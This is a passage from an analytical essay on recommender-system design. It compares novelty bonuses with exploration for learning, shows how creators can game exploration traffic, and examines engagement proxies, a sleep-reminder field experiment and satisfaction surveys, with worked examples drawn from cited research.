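Evidence that surprising content attracts responses for reasons other than its value would strengthen the inference. The best-known study of sharing, *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some three million people shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and they reached more people, faster. The study measured novelty by comparing the stories a sample of users shared with the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. False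 stories differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

This fits the argument about shock well. A false story can be more surprising than a true one because its author does not have to stick to what happened, and people can share it without gaining anything from it. But the study is observational, so it doesn't prove that novelty caused the sharing. False stories may also have been more alarming, more partisan or better told.

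*Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) also narrowed the result by reanalysing the data. When it compared true and false stories that had spread to the same number of people, nearly all the differences in the pattern of spread disappeared. False stories still spread to more people, as one would expect if each person who sees them is slightly more likely to pass them on. This simpler finding is what matters for a novelty term, because the term rewards a response rather than a particular pattern of spread.

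The findings about retweets may not apply to a recommender's multiplier. Retweeting means choosing to show something to others, while completing a video may only mean that the viewer kept watching. Many false stories are also about subjects their readers follow closely, such as politics, so a recommender would not count them as new topics. The study supports the claim that surprising material can attract responses easily, but it did not test a system that rewards novelty.

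### Gates, caps and filters

The most direct defence is a relevance gate, which rewards novelty only if an item is good enough on other grounds. If novelty counted only for videos with a completion rate of at least 50%, C would get no bonus and A would return to the feed. However, the system has no completion data for a new upload and must rely on a prediction, which is least reliable for the most novel videos. A gate also does little against shock content, because it usually measures relevance by the same clicks and completions that shocking videos attract.

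Chen and colleagues' recommender effectively had another restriction, since it could choose only from items that were already popular. It could not recommend an upload that nobody had watched, however novel it was. This may have protected the system from large amounts of filler, but it also excludes good videos that nobody has discovered yet, so a platform would need ordinary exploration to find them.

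Capping novelty at five bits in the weighted sum would limit its bonus to 0.25. A new video would then need a completion rate above 40% to displace A and above 60% to displace B, so neither C nor pure noise could enter the feed. Replacing A would lose at most 0.2 completions and replacing B at most 0.1, for a maximum loss of 0.3 per feed. But a steady stream of new videos with a 45% completion rate would still keep A out forever. The cap would also give the same bonus to a video that one user in 32 has seen and one that nobody has seen, which matters if the aim was to promote obscure work.

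Quality filters use a separate model to remove bad videos before the recommender rewards novelty. Such a model can block the crudest filler, and it may be the only one of these defences that could recognise shock content. But its quality score is another proxy, and creators can learn what it accepts. Kapwing's definition of slop refers to carelessness and to the reasons for making a video, which can't be seen directly in the video itself. Careless work will probably become harder to recognise as generation tools improve. Geo News cites a finding by *The Guardian* that about 10% of YouTube's fastest-growing channels consisted entirely of slop despite the platform's measures against "inauthentic content". This shows that a good deal of slop got through, but not how much the measures stopped.

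### Rewarding learning progress

Gates, caps and filters all keep paying for novelty and try to exclude its worst sources. A different approach pays for improvement in the system's predictions:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning

For the random pixel, the best prediction has an error of 0.25 before and after, so watching it brings no reward. The idea also dates from 1991. Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic* why it is hard to apply. A single observation gives a noisy measure of progress, and early in training it is unclear whether the model's error will eventually fall. They train a second network to estimate how much error will remain in each situation once learning is complete, and reward only the error above that level. This worked better than rewarding raw error or visits to rarely seen situations, but they tested it only in a small grid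 world they designed for the purpose.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the model would have made. The paper proves that, under assumptions that include a simple form of random noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In a basic test, one handwritten digit always led to the same image and another led to a random one. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps, but a bonus for distance from earlier observations kept favouring the random images.

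They also compared methods in a version of Mountain Car without its usual rewards. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored, averaged over five runs.

| What the bonus rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
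| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error on features that the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The learning-progress bonus lost the least when noise was present, but three other bonuses explored more without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. Its protection against noise therefore comes with less exploration in settings where surprise is a good guide, although Hou and colleagues found a smaller reduction or none in some of their other tests.

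Rewarding learning progress can also encourage useless learning. Lidayan and colleagues note that rewarding information distracts an agent when the environment contains many irrelevant things to learn. A recommender could keep getting better at predicting the images in each new series of generated cartoons without choosing better videos for anyone. Rewarding the value of information instead would avoid this problem, but that value is much harder to calculate.

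Lidayan and colleagues propose keeping part of the reward for surprise but subtracting it when the agent leaves the surprising state. They use the error of a fixed model as a potential. Suppose this potential is 10 in front of the television and zero elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The agent then receives 9.9 for arriving at the television, −0.1 for each further step there, and −10 for leaving. It still has a reason to look at the television once, but not to stay.

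These two repairs work because they stop rewarding novelty that persists. That is a real loss for designers who wanted a lasting supply of unfamiliar videos. An obscure lecture on rook endings, whose audience the system can already predict, would receive no reward for learning progress, even if hardly any chess fan had heard of it.

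## How creators can exploit exploration traffic

Exploration does not change a recommender's objective, but it does give creators a new way to game the system. The system shows some videos because it has little data on them, so a creator can get more showings by uploading more unknown videos or by distorting the data it collects from the first viewers. Gaming exploration may still gain creators less, and stop working sooner, than gaming a lasting novelty term in the objective.

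### Why a trial is worth having

A new video normally has to compete with videos that have long records of engagement. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system in which new items compete only with each other for a dedicated share of the traffic. The platform distributes billions of showings among millions of items.

A trial can also lead to much larger audiences. *After One-Click Video* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to explain the "traffic pools" of video platforms, in which a newcomer's video first goes to about a hundred people. If it does better than similar videos, it goes to about five hundred, and then to larger pools until it fails. Views also bring income, since creators of long videos on YouTube get 55% of the net advertising revenue.

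*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) models creators who leave a platform if they get too few showings in a month. In one example, half the users enjoy only the first of two creators, and the other half enjoy only the second. Out of every 100 showings, the first creator needs 10 and the second needs 60. If the platform shows users only the creator they enjoy, the second gets about 50 showings, so she soon leaves and half the users have nothing they like. If the platform also shows her work to about a fifth of the other users, she stays, and total enjoyment is about 90% of the maximum instead of 50%. But if her fans are only a tenth of the users, the platform does better by letting her leave.

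The platform learns nothing from these subsidised showings, because in the example it already knows who likes what. In the model, the platform also knows how many showings each creator needs. In practice, a creator could presumably ask for more than she needs.

### Duplicates and re-uploads

The upper-confidence-bound rule scores each video separately, so a copy starts with no showings and a full exploration bonus. When A, B and C compete for one place, the full rule gives C about 110 of the first million showings. A thousand copies of C would together get about 110,000 showings, and the feed would lose about 55,000 completions.

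In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) prove that under this rule a creator can always gain by adding copies, whatever other creators do and however good the videos are. If copies are free, creators have no reason to stop, and regret grows linearly. In a simulation with five creators whose videos succeeded 50% to 90% of the time, the weakest creator's revenue rose almost in proportion to the number of copies, while the strongest creator gained far less from copying.

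Their remedy is to explore creators first and videos second. The system chooses the creator with the highest value of

average reward of the creator's videos + √(2 · ln t / N),

where N counts the showings of all that creator's videos together. It then applies the same kind of rule to choose among them. C's creator now gets about 110 showings in the first million however many copies she uploads. The copies only make it harder for the system to find her best work, so not copying is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other whatever the rest do.

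Regret is again logarithmic if creators know which of their videos is best and upload only that one. In simulations where all creators uploaded copies anyway, including the creator of the best video, losses grew almost linearly, possibly because the copies made that video hard to find. Losses stayed low when only the creator of the best video uploaded no copies. A more robust version considers only a limited random sample of each creator's videos. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of showings, which is slower than linear growth but much faster than logarithmic growth.

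Creators seldom know which video will succeed, and *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) shows that the first remedy fails under this uncertainty. Suppose a creator has two videos, each equally likely to be a hit or a flop, and copies one of them blindly. The system then has either an extra hit to find or an extra flop to waste showings on. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, copying can benefit the creator on average, even without competitors. It no longer does if the system gives every video a fixed number of trials and then commits to the best, applying this procedure separately to creators and to each creator's videos. However, a fixed schedule uses trials less efficiently, and nobody has established whether a method that adapts as it learns could also remove the benefit of copying.

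Uploading copies of a video also gives a creator more chances to have it promoted. Suppose a traffic pool promotes a video if at least 60 of its first 100 viewers finish it. A video with a true completion rate of 50% passes about 2.8% of the time, so 25 uploads give it a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. But if the next pool requires the same 60% from 500 viewers, the chance of a copy passing there is roughly one in 200,000.

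Platforms can also act against duplicates directly. Shin, Lee and Ok cite policies from YouTube and AdSense, Google's advertising service, as examples of detecting duplicated content and blacklisting its owners. They warn that detection can be inaccurate or too expensive. A strict ban also blocks re-uploads, which sometimes correct a recommender's mistake. If B's first three viewers all left, a simple bonus of 1/√n would never give it another chance in a one-place feed where A holds the place, but a second upload would. Transferring the old record to the new upload stops the count from restarting, but it also preserves the mistake.

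### Misleading titles and tags

A creator can keep a single upload and make it look better than it is. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, analyse this as a game. Each creator chooses a title and thumbnail, which determine the click rate s, and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The average reward after a click, μ, is fixed. The platform wants clicks but also wants titles to be accurate, so it values a showing at, for example,

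u(s, μ) = s · μ − λ · (s − μ)².

Here λ is the penalty for a mismatch. With λ = 5, the value used in their simulations, the ideal click rate is 1.1 · μ. If B's 70% completion rate is used as its reward μ after a click, its ideal click rate is 77%, which gives the platform a value of 0.51 per showing.

B's creator has little reason to stop there. If the platform picks the video with the highest μ, B wins with any title, so its creator raises the click rate to 100% and the platform's value falls to 0.25. Picking the video with the highest u helps only partly. A's value is at most 0.38, so B's creator can exaggerate until B's value drops to 0.38, at a click rate of about 94%. In both cases the platform knows s and μ exactly, so better data alone would not solve the problem.

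The remedy is to threaten creators with exclusion:

1. The platform announces its rule, and creators choose their titles.
2. For each video, it estimates the click rate and the reward after a click, with margins of √(2 · ln T / n). T is the planned number of showings, and n is the number of showings for the first estimate and of clicks for the second.
3. It shows the video with the highest plausible reward after a click.
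4. It removes a video permanently once its click rate is clearly too high or too low for every plausible value of μ.
5. If no videos remain, it chooses at random from all of them.

With 50,000 planned showings and results close to the averages, a title that everyone clicks would get C excluded after about 160 showings and B after about 1,800. The best video's creator has the most to lose from exclusion, so in equilibrium (when no creator can gain by changing only her own title) its click rate stays close to the ideal. Weaker videos get fewer showings, which makes exaggeration harder to detect, so their creators can exaggerate more. In simulations where creators gradually adjusted their titles, the best video's click rate settled near the ideal, while under the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule all click rates stayed near 100%.

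The threat of exclusion works only if exclusion is permanent. A creator who can re-upload the video under a new name gets another 160 showings, or 1,800, each time.

When a new video is first shown, the system has no viewer responses and has to judge it by its content, cover and title. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) demonstrates an attack that raises the exposure of new videos by editing their covers and titles in ways that survive the platform's compression. The proposed defence ranks new videos by the video alone. In the study, a model given only the video ranked new items better than one also given covers and titles. If that holds on live platforms, the defence would sacrifice little ranking accuracy, though creators could still tailor the video itself to the model.

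Tags and descriptions can mislead the system in a similar way. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, study a platform that predicts rewards from features that creators report. Even if the platform knows exactly how features relate to rewards, creators make all their items look about equally good, and regret grows in a straight line. The remedy compares the predictions with the results and removes an item permanently if

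total predicted reward > total observed reward + 2 · √(n · ln T).

If the completion rate predicted from C's tags is 70% and the actual rate is 20%, the platform removes C after about 175 showings, again with T = 50,000. Honest reporting is then nearly, but not exactly, the best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no method can guarantee both exact honesty and low regret when responses are noisy.

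### Faked early responses

A creator can also falsify the responses themselves, for instance with fake accounts or with discounts for customers who leave good ratings. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, assume that each creator can alter recorded rewards only up to a fixed total, and call the sum of these budgets B (not to be confused with video B). They prove that for upper confidence bounds, epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling, regret is at most of the order of

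max(B, K · ln T),

where K is the number of options. The damage therefore grows no faster than the budget. Under upper confidence bounds, a creator does best to spend everything at the first showing.

In the two-place feed with the simple bonus of 1/√n, suppose a hundred fake accounts complete C before anyone else sees it. C then gets 133 real showings instead of six before it drops out, and the feed loses about 53 completions. Real views gradually dilute the fake completions, so the creator has to keep buying more to stay in the feed.

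This robustness depends on the assumption that nobody can lower the best option's recorded reward. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without this assumption, a budget that grows only logarithmically can make regret grow linearly. A newcomer is especially vulnerable to sabotage because its record is short. Under the simple bonus, a rival can permanently remove video B from the one-place feed if the rival's fake accounts are its first three viewers.

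### Effort and collusion

The way a system learns also affects how much creators put into their work. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models creators who choose how much value to pass on and how much to keep. On a video platform, keeping value might mean adding more advertising. In the paper's example, one creator can provide a value of 1 per showing and another 0.8. If they compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8, gets nearly all the showings and keeps about 0.2 each time. If neither passes on anything, the system cannot tell them apart and splits the showings equally, so they keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per round.

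They prove that for every algorithm with low worst-case regret, there are cases where such collusion is an approximate equilibrium and the platform gets almost nothing. In a remedy modelled on second-price auctions, the platform asks creators what they can provide, pays them for honest answers, and then requires the best creator to provide what the second-best could offer. These results show that collusion is possible, but not how likely it is. On a large platform, creators would have to coordinate with many rivals and notice when someone broke the arrangement.

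Low effort doesn't require any coordination. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study creators who make something new at every step and care less about later rewards than about immediate ones. The platform uses variants of Hedge or EXP3, standard learning algorithms that gradually shift showings towards creators with better records. For Hedge, effort in equilibrium is at most

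effort(t) ≤ [ η · (1 − γ) · β / (1 − β) ]^(1/(c − 1)).

The learning rate η sets how strongly new results change later choices, γ is the share of random showings, β is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, and c sets how fast costs rise with effort. An effort of 1 costs as much as one recommendation earns. With β = 0.9, c = 2, γ near 0 and a typical learning rate of η = 1/√t at step t, the limit is 0.09 around step 10,000 and 0.009 around step one million. The limit falls because good work brings hardly any extra showings later as η shrinks.

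The limit also falls as γ rises, because creators receive random showings regardless of quality. Exploration traffic can therefore weaken the incentive to do good work, although the formula gives only an upper limit. In a live experiment by Su and colleagues, however, creators made more successful videos after exploration increased.

Hu and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set quality. With two creators and the same β and c, effort then stays near 0.67, but with a hundred it is only about 0.09, because each creator can expect just a hundredth of the showings. A second algorithm assigns creators to different groups of users and avoids much of this loss. Both algorithms assume that the platform learns the quality of everything creators make, even what it has not shown, but a system that needs exploration doesn't have that information.

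### What gaming earns

In the running example, 20% of viewers complete C. On a platform with a billion users and a novelty weight of 0.05 (the last row), a new upload like C outranks A until 1.95 million people have seen it.

| Source of the showings | Showings per upload | Uploads needed for 1.95 million showings |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus of 1/√n | 6 | about 325,000 |
| The same bonus, plus 100 fake completions | 133 | about 14,700 |
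| Exploration until 100 completions, with no exit for failures | 500 | about 3,900 |
| Lasting novelty term | 1.95 million | 1 |

In the first two rows, the system drops C because of how real viewers respond to it. With the novelty term, the system keeps C even though it has already measured C's completion rate.

A creator who can keep fooling viewers may stay in the feed after the trial. If the system measures reward by clicks, a misleading title also helps in the ordinary ranking. But this exploits the objective, and a system without exploration would have the same weakness.

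The limits in the first three rows apply per upload rather than per creator, so when uploads are free, a creator can get around them by uploading more. Counting showings by creator limits each creator's total, and Shin, Lee and Ok argue that identities are harder to copy than videos because registration can require a bank account or a social security number. Where opening an account takes only an email address, a thousand accounts can collect as much exploration traffic as a thousand copies of a video. Generated videos make this worse because each can differ enough to escape a duplicate check. *After One-Click Video* predicts that the traffic-pool mechanism will fail.

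Reserving a fixed share of the feed for exploration limits how much users lose when creators exploit it. If the share is 6%, as it was on Facebook Watch, copied videos cannot take more than 6% of the showings, however many are uploaded. But honest newcomers need those same slots, so the copies can stop the system from discovering good videos even while most of the feed looks normal.

Free uploads also help creators exploit a novelty term, since each upload starts with maximum novelty. Recognising exact copies would help limit abuse of both novelty and exploration for learning, because the platform could combine the copies' records and viewer counts. New filler that is not a copy would still receive the maximum novelty score, even if thousands of similar clips had failed. A system that explores for learning can use those failures to predict that the next clip will fail too, so a trial would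 add little information and the system can show the clip rarely or not at all.

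## What exploration does to a flawed target

Exploration for learning does not change the objective, which is an advantage only if the objective is good. If engagement is a poor proxy for what users value, a system that explores optimizes for engagement with better information.

### Errors that data can and cannot remove

The gap between what a video is worth to users and what the system predicts has two parts:

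value − predicted engagement = (value − true engagement) + (true engagement − predicted engagement)

Exploration shrinks the second part, because each time the system shows an item, it gets another response to learn from. More responses don't change the first part, which is the source of Goodhart's law.

Suppose 80% of viewers complete a shocking video, E, and three-quarters of those who complete it regret having watched. A viewer who finishes a video and is glad counts as +1, one who finishes and regrets it as −1, and one who leaves as 0. E then averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 per showing. For simplicity, assume everyone who finishes A or B is glad. The system has no data on E and predicts a completion rate of 30%, so it would never show E without exploration. With an exploration bonus, the system shows E a few times, most viewers finish it, and the estimate rises towards 80%. The bonus then fades,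 but the system keeps showing E because its estimated completion rate is now high.

| Feed | Completions | Glad viewers minus regretful viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, before the system learns about E | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| E and B, afterwards | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The system now predicts E's completions perfectly, but its score for E has risen from 0.3 to 0.8, further from E's value of −0.4. The earlier underestimate of completions had protected users by accident. Some shock content needs a novelty term to get into the feed, but E's completion score is high enough without one.

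Free information cannot lower an ideal planner's score on the objective on average, because the planner can ignore it. It can still leave users worse off, because the planner uses it to pursue an objective that differs from what they value. Exploration also finds good videos like B. Whether it helps users overall depends on how many underrated videos resemble B and how many resemble E, and completion data is not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

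Some evidence suggests that people regret much of what recommenders show them. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), which analysed 34,000 smartphone screenshots, participants regretted recommended content and comment threads most, and searching and messaging less. Renjie Bao of Princeton University estimates that paying users of an American short-drama app watch 82.1% more than they intended, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Bao infers their intentions from the credit packages they bought, and estimates that a temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average. Episodes last about one minute, so a viewer can complete several before the temptation passes. Neither study tracked individual videos that viewers completed and then regretted, so E's numbers are still invented.

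### The sleep-reminder campaign

A large field experiment suggests that data from a well-meant intervention can help a recommender pursue engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform wanted to reduce late-night use and to be seen doing so.

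From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it added a constant b to the ranking score of these clips:

score = usual score + b, if the user is in the treatment group, the time is between 1 and 5 a.m., and no reminder has yet appeared in the user's feed

Each user therefore got at most one boosted clip, in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day. The platform did not disclose b. It put 10% of its users in the treatment group, and Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group who were active on the first day. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group.

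| Time spent during the campaign week | Whole treatment group | Users who got a reminder because of the boost (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| On the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| On the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Watching live streams | no significant change | no significant change |

The last column assumes that the treatment affected users only by putting a reminder in their feeds.

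The effects outlasted the boost. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher than in the control group one week after the campaign, and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Several of those six weekly estimates are only marginally significant. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign did not change their behaviour. Among users who had not opened it at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2.4%. The message may have worked as intended on a few of them, although this result is also only marginally significant.

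### The forced-exploration account

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign acted as "forced exploration". On their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the mistake. Their model adds a cost of changing the policy, which creates an "inaction zone" where small corrections have no effect. If the system's belief about a taste is m and the true taste is θ, new data with weight ω move the belief to

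(1 − ω) · m + ω · θ,

and the policy changes only if the move, ω · |θ − m|, exceeds a threshold. Take m = 0.2, θ = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1. Routine data with a weight of 0.1 move the belief by 0.04, so nothing happens. If the campaign's data have a weight of 0.5, the belief moves by 0.2 and the feed changes. The new policy then remains after the boost ends.

Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share about anime was 2.5% higher. The shares for cars and books were 1.8% and 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so games made up about 4.07% of the feed instead of 3.92%. The largest gains tended to be in categories that, before the campaign, had appeared especially often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which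 is odd if the system had just discovered a hidden demand for it.

The mix could also have shifted for a simpler reason. The ranking takes the time of day into account, and the treatment group now spent more of its app time at night. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. and more about cars during the day, the averages would move even if the system had learned nothing about anyone's tastes. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help settle this.

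Luo and colleagues considered whether the clips had instead worked as advertisements for celebrities. If so, conversion rates (the share of recommended videos that users played) should have risen especially in celebrity-related categories. But they rose in almost all categories, with no significant link to celebrity content. The researchers think the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They concede that the clips might have made users fonder of the platform in general, but users did not watch more live streams, which the video recommender does not select.

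Differences between users provide weaker evidence. The theory predicts the largest effect where the system had most to learn, which Luo and colleagues take to be among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. They divided users into five groups by how much they had seen. During the campaign week, the celebrity share of the feed rose by 1.1% in the second-highest group, 1.7% in the third-highest, 0.6% in the two lowest, and not at all in the highest. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The largest rise occurring in the lowest groups would also have fitted the idea that the system had been showing too little celebrity content.

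Luo and colleagues reject persuasion by the clips and the novelty of seeing them as explanations, because either effect should have worn off quickly and had little influence on unrelated categories. They also reject habit formation, arguing that habits would repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the mix. But the timing fits habit rather well, since only late-night use was still clearly higher by the eighth week. Better knowledge of users' tastes would presumably have increased daytime viewing too, whereas a habit of staying up later might not have.

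Luo and colleagues could only infer that the recommender had learned, because they had logs of what users saw and did but could not inspect how it represented each user. The platform could test this more directly by leaving responses to the reminders out of the training data for half the treatment group, much as Mahajan and colleagues tested exploration data at Facebook Watch.

If the account is right, the platform collected data by trying to reduce late-night use, and its recommender used that data to increase late-night use, because the ranking still rewarded predicted viewing, likes and shares. The experiment did not measure whether users were worse off. Some of the extra viewing may have been worthwhile, although the platform had launched the campaign because it considered late-night use excessive.

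### How much an engagement maximiser explores

A flawed objective can also lead to too little exploration. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows a user two items at each visit. In their main numerical example, a popular item has an average utility of 1 for everyone. A niche item has a utility of

(1 − p)/p for a small share p of users, and −1 for the rest,

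which averages zero. Doing something else also has an average utility of zero. Chance adds some variation at each visit, and the user picks whichever of the three options is best for her at that moment. Engagement counts the visits at which she picks one of the two items, while utility counts how much she gets from her choice. A discount factor δ close to 1 means that the platform is patient.

In the model, a user shown two popular items has an 84.5% chance of picking one. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this chance to 75.5% for most users and raises it to almost 100% for a fan. Trying the niche item therefore loses nine percentage points with nearly everyone and gains at most 15.5 with a rare fan, even if the fan enjoys it a hundred times as much. Besbes and colleagues prove that for any δ, always showing two popular items maximises engagement if fans are rare enough.

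They compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and, after each choice, updates the probability that the user is a fan. If that probability falls below its starting value, the policy switches permanently to popular items. The table shows the results when fans are extremely rare.

| δ | Engagement, compared with always popular | Utility, compared with always popular |
|---|---|---|
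| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss of engagement almost disappears for a patient platform because a few trials matter little over a long relationship. Utility approaches what a platform could achieve if it knew every user's taste from the start. The policy learns only from which item the user picks and never measures utility.

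The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that a niche item's utility averages zero across users. As fans become rarer, each must enjoy the item more to keep the average at zero. If one user in a thousand is a fan, she gets a utility of 999 from it, and the rise of about 54% in average utility comes entirely from people like her. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme distributions. The platform did not know the distribution and tried both kinds of item for a fixed period. Exploration still gave patient platforms a clear gain in utility with a tiny loss of engagement, but only where few users liked niche items.

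The platform's patience also affects how rare fans can be before exploration stops increasing engagement. By the same formulas, the engagement gained from exploring exceeds the engagement lost at δ = 0.99 if more than about one user in 160 is a fan. At δ = 0.999, one in 1,600 is enough. So a patient engagement maximiser will look for moderately rare tastes and neglect only the rarest. It will stop exploring when further exploration no longer raises engagement, even if users would benefit from more in other ways.

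The adaptive policy explores more than that. Like ordinary exploration, it stops once it has learned the user's taste. But when fans are very rare, engagement alone cannot justify the trials. Designers would have to add them because they care about something the objective leaves out.

This result is more encouraging than the case of video E because users in the model always choose what is best for them. Engagement can understate how much a user likes an item, but she never picks one she would be better off without. If she did, the adaptive policy would treat the choice as a sign that she was a fan and show her more of the same. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to future work.

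### When exposure changes tastes

So far, we have treated showing an item as a way to measure a user's tastes without changing them. But psychologists have long known of a "mere exposure effect", in which people come to like things more simply because they have encountered them before. Earlier work described in *Ex2Vec* (2023) models this effect by moving a user's tastes slightly towards each item she interacts with.

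Suppose a user has a 30% chance of completing a cooking video, and each showing raises that chance by a tenth of its distance from 100%. (The real effect is probably much smaller.) After six showings, her chance is 63%, and cooking overtakes video A. Her average chance over those six showings was 45%, which is higher than her original chance and lower than her current one, because the showings meant to measure her taste for cooking videos also increased it.

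Exposure can also reduce liking. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, found that listeners' interest in new songs on the music service Deezer rose over the first few plays, peaked and then declined. Listeners largely chose what to replay, so this pattern may partly reflect which songs they liked from the start.

Experimental evidence indicates that recommendations affect users as well as measuring their preferences. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommending a film made users more likely to watch it, by more than exposure alone could explain. Recommendations also changed what users believed about the films and led them to look for more information. These are changes in belief rather than taste, but the two can't be distinguished from a log of who watched what.

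Longer changes to a feed may alter how much people want to use it. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch off personalisation for four weeks. Afterwards, these users spent less time on the app than a control group and had a lower opinion of it. The lack of recent data may have made their recommendations worse, though that is unlikely to be the only reason, because another group also left the app without recent data by not using it for the four weeks, and its later use did not change significantly.

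The guarantees about regret assume that each option has a fixed completion rate, so they may not hold when users' tastes change. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) models a recommender that tries something random at fixed intervals and otherwise repeats whatever has earned the largest reward. If the user's opinions change between recommendations, the system is comparing rewards earned under different opinions.

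An objective that counts long-term engagement also rewards changes in users' tastes that make them watch more. The system doesn't need to represent tastes explicitly, because a policy that shifts them in that direction will have better results in the log. The sleep-reminder campaign may have created some of the interest that Luo and colleagues think it revealed.

### Exploring with satisfaction surveys

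If the target is the problem, designers can explore in the same way but measure something closer to what users value. Suppose the system counted a success for E when a viewer said she was glad to have watched. E's success rate would be 20%, the same as C's completion rate, and E would drop out of the feed as quickly as C once the system had enough answers.

Answers are scarce, however. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A small box under the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". It appears in about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a click, so the platform gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. With the simple exploration bonus of 1/√n,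 C dropped out after six showings, but collecting six survey answers would take at least 60,000 showings.

Platforms therefore train a model to predict satisfaction from the survey answers they have. Kuaishou's system gives the survey data a small set of parameters of their own, so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times don't outweigh them, and uses the result to adjust the main ranking. Li and colleagues report that satisfaction improved in live tests. Wang, Jiao and colleagues also relied on satisfaction in the filter that decided who should see a new video, so this kind of signal can already guide exploration.

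Kuaishou's question may come too early to catch a video like E. It can appear after seven seconds of viewing or halfway through the video, and Li and colleagues say that it captures the immediate experience. To support its validity, they show that satisfied users also engage more than usual and dissatisfied users less. This suggests that users aren't answering carelessly, but the more closely answers follow engagement, the less they can help identify videos that people watch and regret.

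Meta runs a different survey on Facebook Reels, asking randomly chosen users to rate from one to five how closely a video fits their interests (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers recommends more niche, high-quality videos and increases engagement, retention and satisfaction. But someone who can't look away from accident videos might well say that another one matches her interests, so this question could also fail to detect regret.

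Researchers still tend to judge such systems by engagement. *MTRec* (2025) notes that a click doesn't mean the user was satisfied, but then treats a 7% increase in viewing time as proof of better recommendations. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects for bias in satisfaction data and tests the correction on top of Kuaishou's questionnaire model, but it includes watch time and time spent in the app among its measures of satisfaction. A system that stopped showing E might do worse on both measures. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that its survey-based ranking increased engagement and retention, but also that it reduced exposure to low-quality content.

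Asking users the next day would detect regret better, but it would be harder to tell which of several hundred videos caused it. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) simulates this kind of problem. Each recommendation changes a hidden level of satisfaction, and the system gets a reward only when that level passes a threshold. A single trial reveals very little, so the system has to explore whole sequences of recommendations, which takes far more showings than measuring completions.

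## When novelty is something users want

If people tire of the familiar and enjoy discovery, novelty is part of what they value, and an objective without it is incomplete. The case against a lasting novelty term does not apply in that case, because it assumes that novelty stands in for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem becomes a reason to include novelty, because a system whose objective omits it will trade discovery away for whatever the objective does include.

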